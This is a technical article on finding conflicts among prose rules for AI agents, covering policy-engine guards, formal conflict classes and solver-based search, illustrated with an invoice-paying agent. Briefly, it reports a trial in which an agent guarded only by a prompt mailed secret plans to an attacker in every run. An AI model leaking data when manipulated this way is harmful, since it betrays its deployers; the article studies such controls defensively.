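# Detecting conflicts among natural-language rules for AI agents

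## What a rule for an agent says, and when rules conflict

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as sending an email, changing a file or making a payment, by calling outside programs known as tools. The people who deploy an agent govern it mostly with rules written in ordinary prose. A rule is a standing instruction that requires, permits or forbids some action under some condition, and an agent's policy is the set of rules in force for it at a given time. Rules that are each sensible may be impossible to follow together, often in a situation that none of their authors anticipated.

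Researchers in policy-based management, the branch of distributed-systems research on running large computer networks by general rules, have worked on detecting such conflicts since the early 1990s, and legal theorists have done so for longer. The networking researchers assumed that the rules were already in a formal language, but an agent's rules are English sentences, which language models increasingly translate into formal rules.

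### How rules reach an agent and take effect

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well coding agents follow operational rules, lists six sources of prose rules for an agent: the defaults that the agent platform inserts at the start of each run; the system prompt, in which a developer sets the agent's role and general behaviour; the descriptions of tools; the descriptions of skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task; project files such as CLAUDE.md; and the user's current request. Platform developers, tool authors, project maintainers and users write these texts, and none of them has to read what the others wrote. They also differ in authority. A user may ask for something that the deploying organisation prohibits, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) notes. A single document can also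 contain many rules. In *Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) extracted 276 rules from six public agent prompts, with between 12 and 81 in each.

The simplest way for a rule to take effect is for the model to read it and comply, which models often do. Across 60 coding tasks and twelve models, Huang and colleagues found that the models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that came into play. For rules that went against what models do unprompted, the range was 66.1–78.6%. The lower figures are a better guide to the effect of writing a rule, because the higher ones include cases where the model would have done the same thing without it.

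The other way is to put a policy engine between the agent and its tools. A policy engine is software outside the agent that checks each attempted action against formal rules and allows or blocks it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes one called FORGE. FORGE intercepts each action before it has any effect and gathers the relevant facts: which tool, with what arguments, on whose behalf, and which earlier messages or documents may have influenced the attempt. It then evaluates the rules on those facts. It blocks the action if any rule denies it, allows it if at least one rule allows it and none denies it, and applies a default if no rule does either. In a small trial, an agent mailed secret plans to an attacker in all five runs when its only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, and in none with FORGE.

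Such an engine can also enforce company policies. Palumbo and colleagues had the airline and retail policies from a customer-service benchmark translated into formal rules. Each policy was hundreds of lines of prose. Enforcing the rules raised the average task success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail. The agents kept the prose policy in their prompts throughout, so the two methods can be used together. In March 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced a commercial version that lets a team write rules in English and converts them to a formal language called Cedar (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

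### The parts of a rule

Moffett and Sloman (1993), in *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, gave a breakdown of rules that still serves. A rule has a subject (who is to act), an action, a target (what or whom the action affects), a condition that limits when the rule applies, and a modality, which is whether the rule requires, permits or forbids. It must also persist. An order to shut the door, given once and carried out at once, does not count. (They used the word "policy" for a single rule of this kind.)

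For example, an agent might pay a company's invoices under six rules. The agent is the subject of each, and their other four parts are as follows.

| Rule | Modality | Action | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1. Pay every approved invoice by its due date. | requires | pay by the due date | an invoice | someone has approved it |
| R2. Never pay more than $10,000 on one invoice without the finance director's sign-off. | forbids | pay more than $10,000 | an invoice | the finance director has not signed off |
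| R3. Do not contact the finance director outside office hours unless it is urgent. | forbids | contact | the finance director | outside office hours, and not urgent |
| R4. Contractors may be paid on the day their invoice arrives. | permits | pay | a contractor | the invoice arrived today |
| R5. Do not pay anyone whose bank details changed in the last 14 days. | forbids | pay | any payee | the details changed in the last 14 days |
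| R6. Spend no more than $5,000 a month on software. | forbids | spend | software | the month's total would pass $5,000 |

The table makes the rules look tidier than they are. R4 does not specify who pays, so a reader has to infer that it is the agent. Applying R6 requires a record of everything the agent has bought since the start of the month, although the rule appears to cover single purchases. Some engines can keep such a record. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that keep a running total under a budget, but only within one session, which is much shorter than a month.

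Modality needs the most care. A rule is an authorization if it permits or forbids an action, and an obligation if it requires the agent to take an action or refrain from one. For Moffett and Sloman, an action takes place only when an obligation causes the agent to attempt it and an authorization permits the attempt. In one of their examples, a college's network manager has a duty to report on the state of some machines but no authority to query them, while the manager of the public network has the authority but no duty, so nobody writes the report. A policy engine of the kind just described handles only authorizations. It can stop a payment but cannot cause one, so R1 depends on the model even where the engine enforces the other rules. The distinction is also harder to see in English, because "do not pay" can mean either that a guard will stop the payment or that the agent must refrain from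 making it.

### Conflict, gap, ambiguity and violation

Rules conflict when a situation can arise in which no behaviour satisfies every rule that applies. A rule applies, or "governs" in the terms of Yan and colleagues, when its condition holds, whether or not the agent then complies. In one of their examples, from a coding agent's prompt, one rule requires the agent to refactor code that needs it, and another requires it to leave the code alone if the feature a user asks for already exists. Each rule is reasonable, but both apply when a user asks for an existing feature in messy code.

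Other definitions are similar. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in their survey *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, define a conflict as a case where fulfilling one norm causes a violation of another. That wording suits pairs of rules, but it fits less well when three rules clash although any two of them are compatible. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define conflict over the whole set of rules and over time. Under their definition, there is a conflict if a history has broken no rule up to the moment when some rule comes into play, but no continuation of that history satisfies all the rules. Requiring that the history has broken no rule excludes problems an agent caused by an earlier breach.

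Whether two rules conflict can depend on when events happen. In their example, a care robot must open the curtains within 40 minutes of calling for support, but must not open them for 30 minutes after a dressed user asks for them to be opened (an odd rule, chosen for illustration). Suppose the robot calls support at minute 1 and the user asks at minute 11, with the curtains still closed. The robot has 30 minutes left to open them, but the second rule forbids opening them during all 30. If the user had asked at minute 1 instead, the robot could have waited out the ban and opened the curtains in the last ten minutes.

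Rules conflict only when no behaviour can satisfy them all, which is a stricter condition than being hard to follow. *SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, includes a test for conflicting instructions that makes the same distinction. Under that test, a tight word limit makes a task hard, whereas a demand for one sentence in three paragraphs makes it impossible. An invoice agent with 300 invoices due by noon may fail, but that alone does not mean its rules conflict.

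Under the strict definition, a rule that permits an action does not conflict with one that forbids it, because nobody has to use a permission. Suppose a contractor changes bank details on Monday and sends an invoice on Wednesday. R4 permits payment that day and R5 forbids it, but an agent that withholds the payment breaks neither rule. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024), which deals with machine-readable norms, still counts such pairs as conflicts, though it notes a suggestion that the conflict runs in only one direction. Moffett and Sloman rate a conflict between authorising and forbidding the same action as very serious, because an automated system cannot decide whether to let the action proceed. I don't see much disagreement here. The agent can safely withhold payment, whereas a policy engine must either allow or block an attempted payment, and the two rules require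 opposite decisions.

A gap is a situation to which no rule applies. For example, an unapproved $400 invoice arrives from a stationery firm whose bank details have not changed in years. R1 covers only approved invoices, and no other rule forbids paying this one. The rules' author surely meant the agent not to pay it, but never wrote that down. A policy engine handles gaps with a default. AWS's policy engine blocks everything that no rule expressly permits, which is prudent, though to the agent a refusal by default looks much like a refusal by rule.

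A rule is ambiguous when it has two readings. Suppose it is 8 p.m., an approved invoice for $12,000 is due at midnight, and the finance director has not signed off. If a due date a few hours away counts as "urgent" under R3, the agent may call the director and pay if the director approves. The rules conflict only if "urgent" is limited to emergencies such as a fraud in progress, because R3 then forbids the call, R2 forbids the payment without it, and R1 requires the payment by midnight.

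A violation is a breach of a rule that the agent could have followed. For example, the agent might pay an approved $400 invoice on Monday when it was due on Friday and nothing prevented it from paying on time. The payment log would look the same if a conflict between rules had caused the delay. To tell the two apart, someone has to check what else the agent could have done. The distinction matters because a more reliable agent would prevent the violation, but a conflict persists until someone changes the rules or decides which one takes priority.

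### One conflict worked by hand

A furniture supplier changes its bank details on 1 June. On 3 June someone approves its invoice for $4,000, which is due on 10 June. Because the invoice is approved, R1 requires payment between 3 and 10 June. R5 forbids any payment to this supplier until 14 days after the change of bank details, so the first permitted day is 15 June and no payment date satisfies both rules.

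The remaining rules do not resolve the conflict. The sum is below the limit in R2, and none of the six rules lets the finance director waive R5. Paying into the old account would also break R5, which bars any payment to the supplier. The agent can pay on time and break R5, or wait and break R1. Both rules are reasonable, since suppliers expect to be paid on time and a change of bank details is a common sign that a fraudster is posing as the supplier.

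If someone had approved the invoice in May, the agent could have paid it before the change and avoided the problem. But R1 allows the agent to wait until the due date, so waiting would not have broken any rule, and the conflict would still exist from 1 June under Feng and colleagues' definition.

If a policy engine enforces R5, an attempt to pay on 10 June fails. Moffett and Sloman describe the same conflict for an accounts supervisor who must sign approved cheques but is forbidden to sign cheques. They consider it less serious than an action being both permitted and forbidden, because the guard determines whether the action happens. But the cheque still goes unsigned, and they concede that at worst the organisation's work may halt. In the invoice case, the supplier goes unpaid and the engine logs the payment as correctly blocked.

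### What a solver returns

Searching for a common day is a satisfiability problem. A set of formulas is satisfiable if some choice of values for the variables makes all of them true at once. A solver is a program that decides such questions. Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, returns "sat", "unsat", or "unknown" if it cannot determine the answer, according to the user guide *Basic Commands*. After "sat", it can also print values that satisfy the formulas. Logicians call these values a model, which is unrelated to a language model. Solvers of this type handle arithmetic as well as true-or-false variables, and the survey article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* lists scheduling and software verification among their uses.

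To put the furniture invoice to a solver, count days from the change of bank details and let *p* be the day of payment:

- R1: 2 ≤ *p* ≤ 9
- R5: *p* < 0 or *p* ≥ 14

No value of *p* satisfies both constraints, so the solver returns "unsat". If the invoice were due on day 20, R1 would be 2 ≤ *p* ≤ 20, and the solver would return "sat" with an example such as *p* = 14.

That settles one situation, which somebody had to think of first. It is tempting to give the solver R1 and R5 in their general form and ask whether both can be true. They can. Most suppliers have not changed their bank details for months, and the solver need only pick one of those. The useful question is whether some situation leaves the agent no permissible day. Let *c* be the day of the change, *a* the day of approval and *d* the due date. Every day from *a* to *d* falls under the ban when

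*c* ≤ *a* ≤ *d* < *c* + 14

and the solver returns "sat", perhaps with *c* = 0, *a* = 2 and *d* = 9. This time "sat" is the bad news, and the values are a witness: a concrete situation in which the conflicting rules all apply. Yan and colleagues put their question in the same form. They join the conditions of two rules to a formula for the clash between their demands, and keep the pair as a candidate if the whole is satisfiable.

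The middle part of the formula, *a* ≤ *d*, excludes invoices approved after the due date. R1 is impossible to obey for those invoices regardless of R5, so the defect is in R1 alone. The formula also needs to include facts about the world, because otherwise the solver may return a witness that will never occur in practice. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, which documents a solver-based service for checking a chatbot's answers against company rules, gives the example of an account balance that cannot fall below zero.

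That service returns separate results for problems roughly like the four above, as AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains. It returns INVALID when an answer contradicts the rules, IMPOSSIBLE when the rules contradict one another, TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS when the wording is unclear, and NO_TRANSLATIONS when the formal rules have no variables for the content. IMPOSSIBLE also comes back when the question itself is absurd, such as one about an employee who works negative hours, so a person has to check which rules the service lists before concluding that the policy is at fault. The last two results arise in translation, when a language model turns prose into formulas, before the solver starts. Because the solver works only on formulas, its proof that two of them conflict applies to the English sentences only if the formulas mean what the sentences meant.

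## The classes of conflict in policy-based management

Moffett and Sloman asked what kinds of conflict a set of formal rules could contain. They observed that human managers settle conflicts partly by intuition and informal negotiation, and not always well. An automated manager can use neither, so someone has to work out the kinds of conflict in advance. Their classification starts with a rule's modality and the people and things it concerns, both of which a program can read directly from a formal rule.

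### Four modalities and four kinds of overlap

Moffett and Sloman recognise four modalities: permitting, forbidding, requiring and deterring. Deterring is their word for an obligation to refrain, which depends on the subject rather than on a guard. Sloman's talk slides, *Policy Agents*, give the example of tutors who must not tell students their results before the final exam meeting. Students do not need protection from talking with their tutors, and guarding those conversations would be impractical, so the tutors have to restrain themselves.

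Rules of this kind usually name groups, such as the payroll staff or one department's files, rather than individuals, and groups can have members in common. Two rules may share both subjects and targets, only subjects, or only targets, or the subjects of one may be among the targets of the other. Moffett and Sloman argue that two rules cannot conflict without at least one of these four overlaps. This condition is far from sufficient, and it doesn't account for timing. For example, a rule for weekdays and a rule for weekends can share every subject and target but never apply in the same situation.

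Overlaps are normal in any organisation. A manager who delegates part of a department to a deputy keeps authority over that part, so the manager's and deputy's rules share targets. Telling the manager not to interfere avoids a conflict. Lupu and Sloman (1997), in *Conflict analysis for management policies*, hold that preventing overlaps is neither possible nor desirable, and that overlaps do not always lead to conflict. They describe ways to ignore potential conflicts that a precedence rule already settles, so that users have fewer to resolve.

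The overlap condition can exclude many pairs of rules in a network with hundreds of managers, but it excludes far fewer for a single agent. All six invoice rules have the same subject, so all 15 pairs overlap. The longest agent prompt that Yan and colleagues studied contains 81 rules, which makes 3,240 pairs.

### Conflicts visible in the form of the rules

Comparing modalities narrows the set of possible conflicts. If one rule obliges X to achieve goal A on Y and another obliges X not to achieve A on Y, we can tell that they conflict without knowing what A is. Moffett and Sloman call this a conflict of modalities, and they use "goal" for anything from a single action to a broad aim. Such a conflict arises only when the rules have the same subject (X), target (Y) and goal (A).

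Four modalities make six pairs. In two of them the rules agree, because one rule requires what the other permits, or one deters what the other forbids. A classification that Lupu and Sloman published in 1999 counts three of the others as modality conflicts:

- One rule permits an action and another forbids it.
- One rule requires an action and another requires the subject to refrain from it.
- One rule requires an action and another forbids it.

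The sixth pair is a rule that permits an action and a rule that tells the subject not to take it. Moffett and Sloman do not regard this as a conflict, because organisations commonly give someone a power and tell them not to use it until a later situation arises. One of Sloman's examples is a scheduling program that has authority to assign jobs to a pool of computers but must not do so while on standby. The program can comply with both rules by waiting, so the pair is not a conflict under the strict definition either.

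Moffett and Sloman still advise managers to look for such pairs, since people should not hold powers they do not need. The advice seems more pressing for language-model agents than for the automated managers they had in mind, which they assumed always meet their obligations. They noted that instructing people to refrain has often failed, and that it may be necessary to remove the authority itself. An agent whose prompt contains R5 but whose bank credentials let it pay anyone is more like a person in this respect, because models do not follow every rule in their prompts.

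A requirement can also conflict with a system's default if the system blocks every action that no rule permits. In another of Sloman's examples, a rule requires an archiving program to back up staff computers at 1 a.m., but the security administrator has forgotten to permit the backup. The invoice rules have the same flaw because R4 is the only permission among them. An engine that enforced the six rules and blocked everything else would let the agent pay contractors on the day their invoices arrive but would block every other payment.

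Few English readers would notice when a rule imposes an obligation without the permission needed to carry it out, because "pay every approved invoice" sounds like permission to pay. Many versions of deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, include an axiom that obligation implies permission. Moffett and Sloman deliberately leave it out, arguing that organisations often set goals before they have the means to reach them.

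### Conflicts that depend on what the actions do

The other branch of Moffett and Sloman's tree contains five classes of goal conflict, which a reader can recognise only by knowing what the actions do or what they use up.

| Class | What the rules share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of priorities | A limited resource | Two rules between them require more spending than the budget holds. |
| Conflict of duties | Subjects and targets | The same person may enter a payment and sign the cheque for it. |
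| Conflict of interests | Subjects | A bank advises one client on a takeover, and other clients on investments that knowledge of the takeover would influence. |
| Multiple managers | Targets | One rule requires maintenance of a computer and another requires it to run scheduled jobs. |
| Self-management | The subject is also the target | A manager approves the manager's own expenses. |

The modalities do not clash in any of these examples. Two rules that require "maintain" and "schedule" look compatible to anyone who does not know that maintenance takes the computer out of service. For conflicts of duties, Moffett and Sloman suggest a table of goal pairs that someone has declared incompatible, and such a table would also work for the computer example. Once the table exists, conflicts can again be checked mechanically.

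Filling in the table is the hard part, and the completed table applies to only one application. Reiff-Marganiec and Turner (2004), in *Feature Interaction in Policies*, point out that forwarding a call to two telephones at once is impossible on the traditional network but may make sense for calls over the internet. An agent with 40 tools has 780 pairs to consider. Some tools can't be classified at all, because what they do depends entirely on their input, as with a tool that runs shell commands.

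Conflicts of duties, conflicts of interests and self-management involve only permissions. Someone permitted both to enter a payment and to sign the cheque can do one and leave the other to a colleague, so under the strict definition these permissions do not conflict. However, they violate a meta-policy, a rule about rules, that nobody may hold both. Moffett and Sloman admitted that they did not know how to model meta-policies usefully. By the time of Sloman's talk, the researchers were writing them in the logic programming language Prolog, as conditions limiting which permissions could exist together.

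Checking an agent for these classes is still useful because it reveals dangerous combinations of powers. Suppose a company lets its invoice agent both pay suppliers and update their bank details. None of the six rules forbids this combination, but a fraudster would then have to deceive only the agent. R5 would only delay the theft by 14 days.

The conflict of priorities is the least developed class. Moffett and Sloman treat money as a quantity that actions use up, so a £400 fund falls to £100 after an action uses £300, and rules conflict when together they require more than the fund contains. They say their analysis is at an early stage and that progress depends on better ways to represent such resources. This is also the only class they describe as arising among "two or more" rules; the others concern a pair of rules or a single rule.

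### What later classifications added

Nearly thirty years later, *A Categorization of Policy Conflicts in Distributed Systems and Network Management* (Mitropoulos, Gouglidis and Giotsas, 2021) reviewed the schemes that had followed. Some had added faults that are not strictly conflicts, such as redundancy and shadowing. A rule is redundant if another already covers everything it does, and a firewall rule is "shadowed" if earlier rules in the list catch every packet it would have matched. Finding a redundant rule can require outside knowledge. For example, a rule allowing traffic from the National Technical University of Athens is redundant if another allows traffic from all Greek academic institutions, but only someone who knows that the university is one can tell.

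Another addition was the distinction between static conflicts, which a reader can find in the text of the rules, and dynamic ones, which arise only in certain states of the system. Most of the invoice agent's conflicts are dynamic, because they depend on dates, amounts and who has changed a bank account.

Mitropoulos and colleagues then propose their own scheme with four headings: modality, management, interoperability and specification. Modality keeps the earlier classes. For example, a rule that accountants must back up their documents every hour conflicts with a rule that they should refrain when little network capacity is available.

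In their main management example, a hosting company refunds half the bill to a corporate customer who gets poor service and a quarter to an individual. Another rule gives corporate customers priority when both need more network capacity. Suppose the spare capacity is enough to fix the individual's service but not the corporate customer's. The priority rule gives it to the corporate customer, whose service remains poor, and the company pays both refunds. If the individual had received the capacity, the company would have paid only the corporate customer's refund. The rules are compatible with one another, but here they defeat the company's aim of losing as little money as possible.

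Interoperability conflicts are clashes between different technologies. For example, one rule requires customers to reach a web server through an encrypted login, but another admits anyone already logged in to the video server, which checks only network addresses. A customer can therefore reach the web server without the encrypted login. Specification conflicts are flaws in the design of the system itself, such as connecting customers who are entitled to fast video to servers that are permitted to send it only at medium speed.

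These headings make a useful checklist for someone reviewing a whole system, but they stretch the meaning of "conflict" considerably. One management example is a procedure that reserves disk space for a customer before checking whether payment has gone through. The procedure wastes space whenever payment fails, yet a system can follow it exactly. Mitropoulos and colleagues themselves say the remedy is to design the procedure correctly, with the payment check first.

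They also state that rules can conflict even when the organisations behind them do not overlap. In their example, a mobile operator forbids all interception of calls, and a prosecutor from a separate organisation asks for some calls to be intercepted. This is consistent with Moffett and Sloman's 1993 claim, because both rules concern the same calls and therefore share targets.

### Classifying the invoice agent's conflicts

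The invoice agent's rules produce at least four conflicts, and the older scheme has a place for three of them.

| Rules | Situation | Class |
|---|---|---|
| R4 and R5 | A contractor's invoice arrives two days after the contractor changed bank details. | Modality conflict (permitted and forbidden) |
| R1 and R5 | Someone approves an invoice after a change of bank details, and it falls due within 14 days of the change. | Modality conflict (required and forbidden) |
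| R1 and R6 | Two software invoices for $3,000 each arrive, gain approval and fall due in the same month. | Goal conflict (priorities) |
| R1, R2 and R3 | A $12,000 invoice gains approval at 7 p.m. and is due at midnight, and "urgent" in R3 covers only emergencies. | Joint conflict (no class in the tree) |

Both modality conflicts are somewhat harder to see than the label suggests. R4 permits paying "a contractor" and R5 forbids paying "anyone" with new bank details, so a checker needs the information that contractors are among the people the agent pays. A network management system would have that information in its lists of group members. Matching R1 and R5 takes more work. R1 targets an invoice and R5 targets a payee, so somebody first has to rewrite both as rules about paying a given payee on a given day. Comparing the form of the rules then flags a possible conflict for every supplier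 with new bank details, but whether R1 and R5 actually conflict depends on the dates. If the supplier's invoice is not due for another month, for example, the agent can wait.

With R1 and R6, no rule forbids either $3,000 payment at first, but together they exceed the $5,000 limit. This differs a little from Moffett and Sloman's case, in which two rules compete for one fund. Here both demands come from R1, applied to two invoices, and R6 sets the size of the fund. Once the agent has paid one invoice, the conflict becomes a modality conflict, because R1 requires the other payment and R6 forbids it. A policy engine that kept a monthly total would catch the conflict at that point, but the agent would already have determined, perhaps without noticing, which supplier goes unpaid.

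Any two of R1, R2 and R3 leave the agent a way out:

- Under R1 and R2, it can call the finance director, obtain the sign-off (if the director agrees) and pay.
- Under R1 and R3, it can pay without asking.
- Under R2 and R3, it can leave the invoice unpaid.

No option satisfies all three rules. Comparing modalities would flag R1 and R2, because one requires large payments that the other forbids. A reviewer would probably dismiss that pair as harmless, since the agent only has to ask for a sign-off. R3 does not mention payments, so only someone who knows that getting a sign-off means contacting the director would see that it matters. Checking two rules at a time would miss this three-way conflict even with a complete table of incompatible actions, because no two of the actions are incompatible.

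### What carries over to prose

The distinction between modality and goal conflicts applies to English rules as well as formal ones, but the form-only test is harder to apply to English because it assumes that both rules name their subjects, actions and targets in one shared vocabulary. Moffett and Sloman point out that if a scheduling program and a maintenance program each keep their own record of the same computer, the system cannot detect a conflict over that computer. Only the designers can prevent the conflict, by avoiding duplicate records. Prose rules from several authors can easily have the same defect, for example if one writes "vendor" and another writes "payee" for the same party.

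Moffett and Sloman report that, in 1992, Michael and colleagues turned natural-language security policies into logical axioms and looked for contradictions among them. Many of the inconsistencies in that case study came from assumptions about the real world that were embedded in the language.

Permissions are a common place for such assumptions. Reiff-Marganiec and Turner discuss four rules on who may approve orders:

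- Managers can approve orders for their own department.
- Managers can approve urgent orders for any department.
- Junior managers can approve orders under £500.
- Senior managers can approve orders under £5,000.

They find several contradictions, for instance between the rule on urgent orders and the limit for junior managers. A program that compared modalities would find none, because all four rules are permissions. The contradictions appear only when a reader takes "can approve orders under £500" to mean "can approve only orders under £500", as most people would. Similarly, R4 permits paying contractors on the day their invoice arrives, and a reader may well infer that other suppliers have to wait, although R4 contains no such prohibition.

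Many prose rules also have a modality outside the scheme of four. Reiff-Marganiec and Turner treat "want", "prefer" and "must" as modalities too, though "rather fuzzy" ones. In their example, one person urgently must speak at 8 p.m. to another who prefers not to take calls in the evening. Treating the preference as a prohibition would produce a conflict, and ignoring it would lose information. They expect preferences to do more to settle conflicts than to cause them, and here the call goes through because "must" is stronger than "prefer".

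Conflicts between aims are even harder to detect. A prompt may tell an agent to be concise and also to be thorough. Both rules are obligations that apply to the same answer, so their modalities agree, and any conflict between them is a goal conflict. The closest class is multiple managers, with the answer in place of the computer. But maintaining a computer and running jobs on it are incompatible as a matter of fact, whereas the compatibility of concision and thoroughness depends on the question. An answer about office opening hours can be both concise and thorough, but an answer about a company's tax position in six countries probably can't, so no entry in a table of incompatible actions would be right for both questions.

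Policy-based management dealt with aims by refining them into actions, which a checker can compare with other rules. Moffett and Sloman turn the aim of protecting a department's files from fire and disk failure into two actions: a program copies the files to tape at 10 p.m., and an operator takes the tape to another site at 8 a.m. They note that one aim can yield many alternative sets of actions, and whether there is a conflict can depend on which set is chosen. If "be concise" becomes a limit of 150 words and "be thorough" becomes a duty to list every exception to a refund policy, the rules conflict when the list needs more than 150 words, but they might never conflict if the limit is 500.

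In the 1990s, a person had to do this refinement before the software could act. Sloman gives the example of a finance director whose job includes keeping an account between £50,000 and £100,000. Sloman remarks that a policy agent was not intelligent enough to work from such a rule, so a person had to break it down into specific responses to specific events. A language model can act on the general rule directly, so its developers may never write down the specific actions that a conflict checker would need to compare.

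## How a checker searches formal rules for conflicts

If every prose rule has been translated into a formula with the same meaning, a solver can do most of the search for conflicts by checking possible situations. The search can still fail if it considers too few rules at once, or if the solver isn't given facts that any human reader would take for granted.

### Testing one pair at a time

A checker usually starts by listing every pair of rules, which gives 15 pairs for the six invoice rules. It first discards pairs that govern different choices. R3 is about contacting the finance director and the other five rules are about paying, so the checker discards R3's five pairs and keeps ten. Next it discards pairs whose modalities agree, such as R2 and R5, which both forbid payments. Each of the six remaining pairs combines R1, which requires payment, or R4, which permits it, with one of the three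 prohibitions (R2, R5 and R6).

Such filters matter more as a policy grows. The 405 rules examined in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) form over 80,000 pairs, and in almost all of them the two rules govern unrelated behaviour. *Arbiter* (2026), which describes a checker for system prompts, reports that filtering by topic and modality cut about 15,680 comparisons to between 100 and 200.

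For each remaining pair, the checker builds one formula from the first rule's condition, the second rule's condition, and a statement that the two rules' requirements are incompatible. In the formula for R4 and R5, R4 applies to a payment to *x* on day *p*, for an invoice that arrived on day *v*, and R5 applies to a payment to *y* on day *q*, where *y*'s bank details last changed on day *c*.

- R4 applies: *x* is a contractor, and *p* = *v*
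- R5 applies: *c* ≤ *q* < *c* + 14
- The demands clash: *x* = *y* and *p* = *q*

The third line is short because R4 permits what R5 forbids, so the rules conflict whenever both apply to the same payment. The solver returns "sat", perhaps with *c* = 0, *v* = *p* = *q* = 2, and a contractor named Mensah as both *x* and *y*. If R4 covered only contractors whose details had stayed the same for 30 days, the formula would also contain *c* ≤ *p* − 30. The solver would then return "unsat", which proves that the two rules never apply to the same payment.

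The third part is harder to write for an obligation such as R1, which lets the agent choose the day. The formula has to express that in some situation all of the agent's choices fail. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), a system for checking AI-written programs and agents against the original request, defines a conflict as a sequence of inputs for which every possible sequence of outputs breaks some rule.

A simpler version of this definition counts as a conflict any situation that triggers a rule but could not occur if everyone obeyed all the rules. Shashank found that this version reported dozens of false conflicts in a consistent hardware specification. For example, suppose the company adds a seventh rule that the agent must alert the security team if it pays someone within 14 days of a change of bank details. An agent that obeys R5 never triggers this rule, so the simpler version would report a conflict,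 but the rule is a sensible precaution in case the agent breaks R5. The survey *The Conflict Notion and its Static Detection* found five principles of detection in more than forty papers, and concluded that some of these principles have weaknesses when used under the wrong conditions.

### Conflicts among three or more rules

Testing rules in pairs misses conflicts like the one among R1, R2 and R3, where the agent can follow any two of the rules but not all three. Suppose someone approves the $12,000 invoice at 18:00. It is due at midnight, and the finance director has already gone home without signing off. To encode this for a solver, let *P* mean that the agent pays by midnight, *C* that it contacts the director this evening, and *S* that the director signs off.

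- R1: *P*
- R2: if *P*, then *S*
- R3: not *C*
- Background fact: *S* if and only if *C* (the director signs when asked, and only then)

R1 and R2 together require *S*. By the background fact, *S* requires *C*, which R3 rules out. If we remove any one of the three rules, the solver finds a solution. In the pairwise search, the first filter had already removed R3 for governing a different choice. Yan and colleagues use a pairwise test of this kind and acknowledge that it excludes conflicts among more than two rules.

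Logicians call R1, R2 and R3 a minimal unsatisfiable subset. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025), which applies the idea to sets of norms, gives the standard definition of an unsatisfiable subset whose proper subsets are all satisfiable. When checking rules, the checker keeps the background facts in force and counts only the rules as members. A clash between two rules is then a subset of two, and a joint conflict is a subset of three or more. A subset of one is a rule that nobody could obey even if it were the only rule.

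A checker can test every group of three rules in a short policy, but the number of groups rises quickly as rules are added. Yan and colleagues counted 69 rules in the prompt of an agent called Manus. Those rules form 2,346 pairs, 52,394 triples and 864,501 groups of four. The number of subsets of all sizes is 2⁶⁹, or about 590 quintillion.

A solver can avoid most of these by starting with the whole policy in one situation and, if the rules are unsatisfiable together, shrinking the set. The standard procedure, which *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes, removes one rule at a time and puts it back only if the remaining rules are satisfiable without it.

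Suppose the invoice at 18:00 comes from a furniture supplier whose bank details are years old. Removing R1, R2 or R3 lets the agent follow all the remaining rules, so the checker puts each of those back. Removing R4, R5 or R6 leaves the conflict in place, so those stay out. The checker finds the three conflicting rules in six checks, one per rule, and would need 69 checks for a policy of 69 rules.

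This finds one conflict in one situation. To list every minimal conflict, a program has to explore other subsets. Early programs went through the subsets explicitly. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) identifies this as their bottleneck, because the number of subsets grows exponentially. A later algorithm, MARCO, represents the subsets symbolically instead of listing them, and shrinks each unsatisfiable subset it finds to a minimal conflict. It produces results at a fairly steady rate, so a user can start reading conflicts before the search ends.

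A full list of minimal conflicts is useful because a repair has to change at least one rule in each. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026) gives the general result that the minimal repairs are exactly the minimal sets that contain a member of each conflict. Under the strict definition, the invoice rules have three conflicts: R1 with R5, R1 with R6, and R1 with R2 and R3. Deleting R1 would remove all three, but the agent would then have no duty to pay anyone. If R1 stays unchanged, the company has to change R5, R6, and either R2 or R3.

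### The facts a solver needs

The three-way conflict depends on the background fact about the director. Without it, the solver can make *P* and *S* true and *C* false, meaning the director signs off without anyone having asked. This satisfies all three rules, so the solver reports no conflict.

The opposite mistake is to treat the sign-off as a fixed condition that the agent cannot influence. R1 and R2 then conflict over every large invoice that lacks a sign-off, even at 10 a.m. when the director is available. The agent can request a sign-off but cannot grant one. The person writing the formulas therefore has to separate what the agent controls from what other people control, as Shashank's division into inputs and outputs does.

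This separation can change which rules the checker reports as conflicting. The background fact was that the director always agrees. If the director may refuse, R1 and R2 conflict whenever that happens, even without R3. The company may not consider this a conflict, because it may treat a refusal as cancelling the approval. None of the six rules covers that point, so someone has to ask the company.

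| Missing fact | The solver's answer without it | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors are among the payees that R5 covers. | R4 and R5 concern different people. | Missed conflict |
| The director signs off only when asked. | The agent can follow R1, R2 and R3 at 18:00. | Missed conflict |
| The agent can ask for a sign-off. | R1 and R2 clash over every large unsigned invoice. | False alarm |
| The software total returns to zero each month. | A month can begin with $6,000 already spent, so a $20 invoice breaks R6. | False alarm |

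Researchers in policy-based management supplied such facts by hand. In *Policy Conflict Analysis for Quality of Service Management*, Charalambides, Flegkas and colleagues studied rules that divide a network's capacity among classes of traffic. Their checker had a list of which links belong to which network, so it could detect a conflict between a rule about one link and a rule about the whole network. It also had groups of mutually exclusive actions. For example, a network can share out spare capacity equally, proportionally or in stated amounts, and two rules that choose different methods conflict. These groups serve the same purpose as the table of incompatible goals that Moffett and Sloman suggested.

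### Conflicts that build up over time

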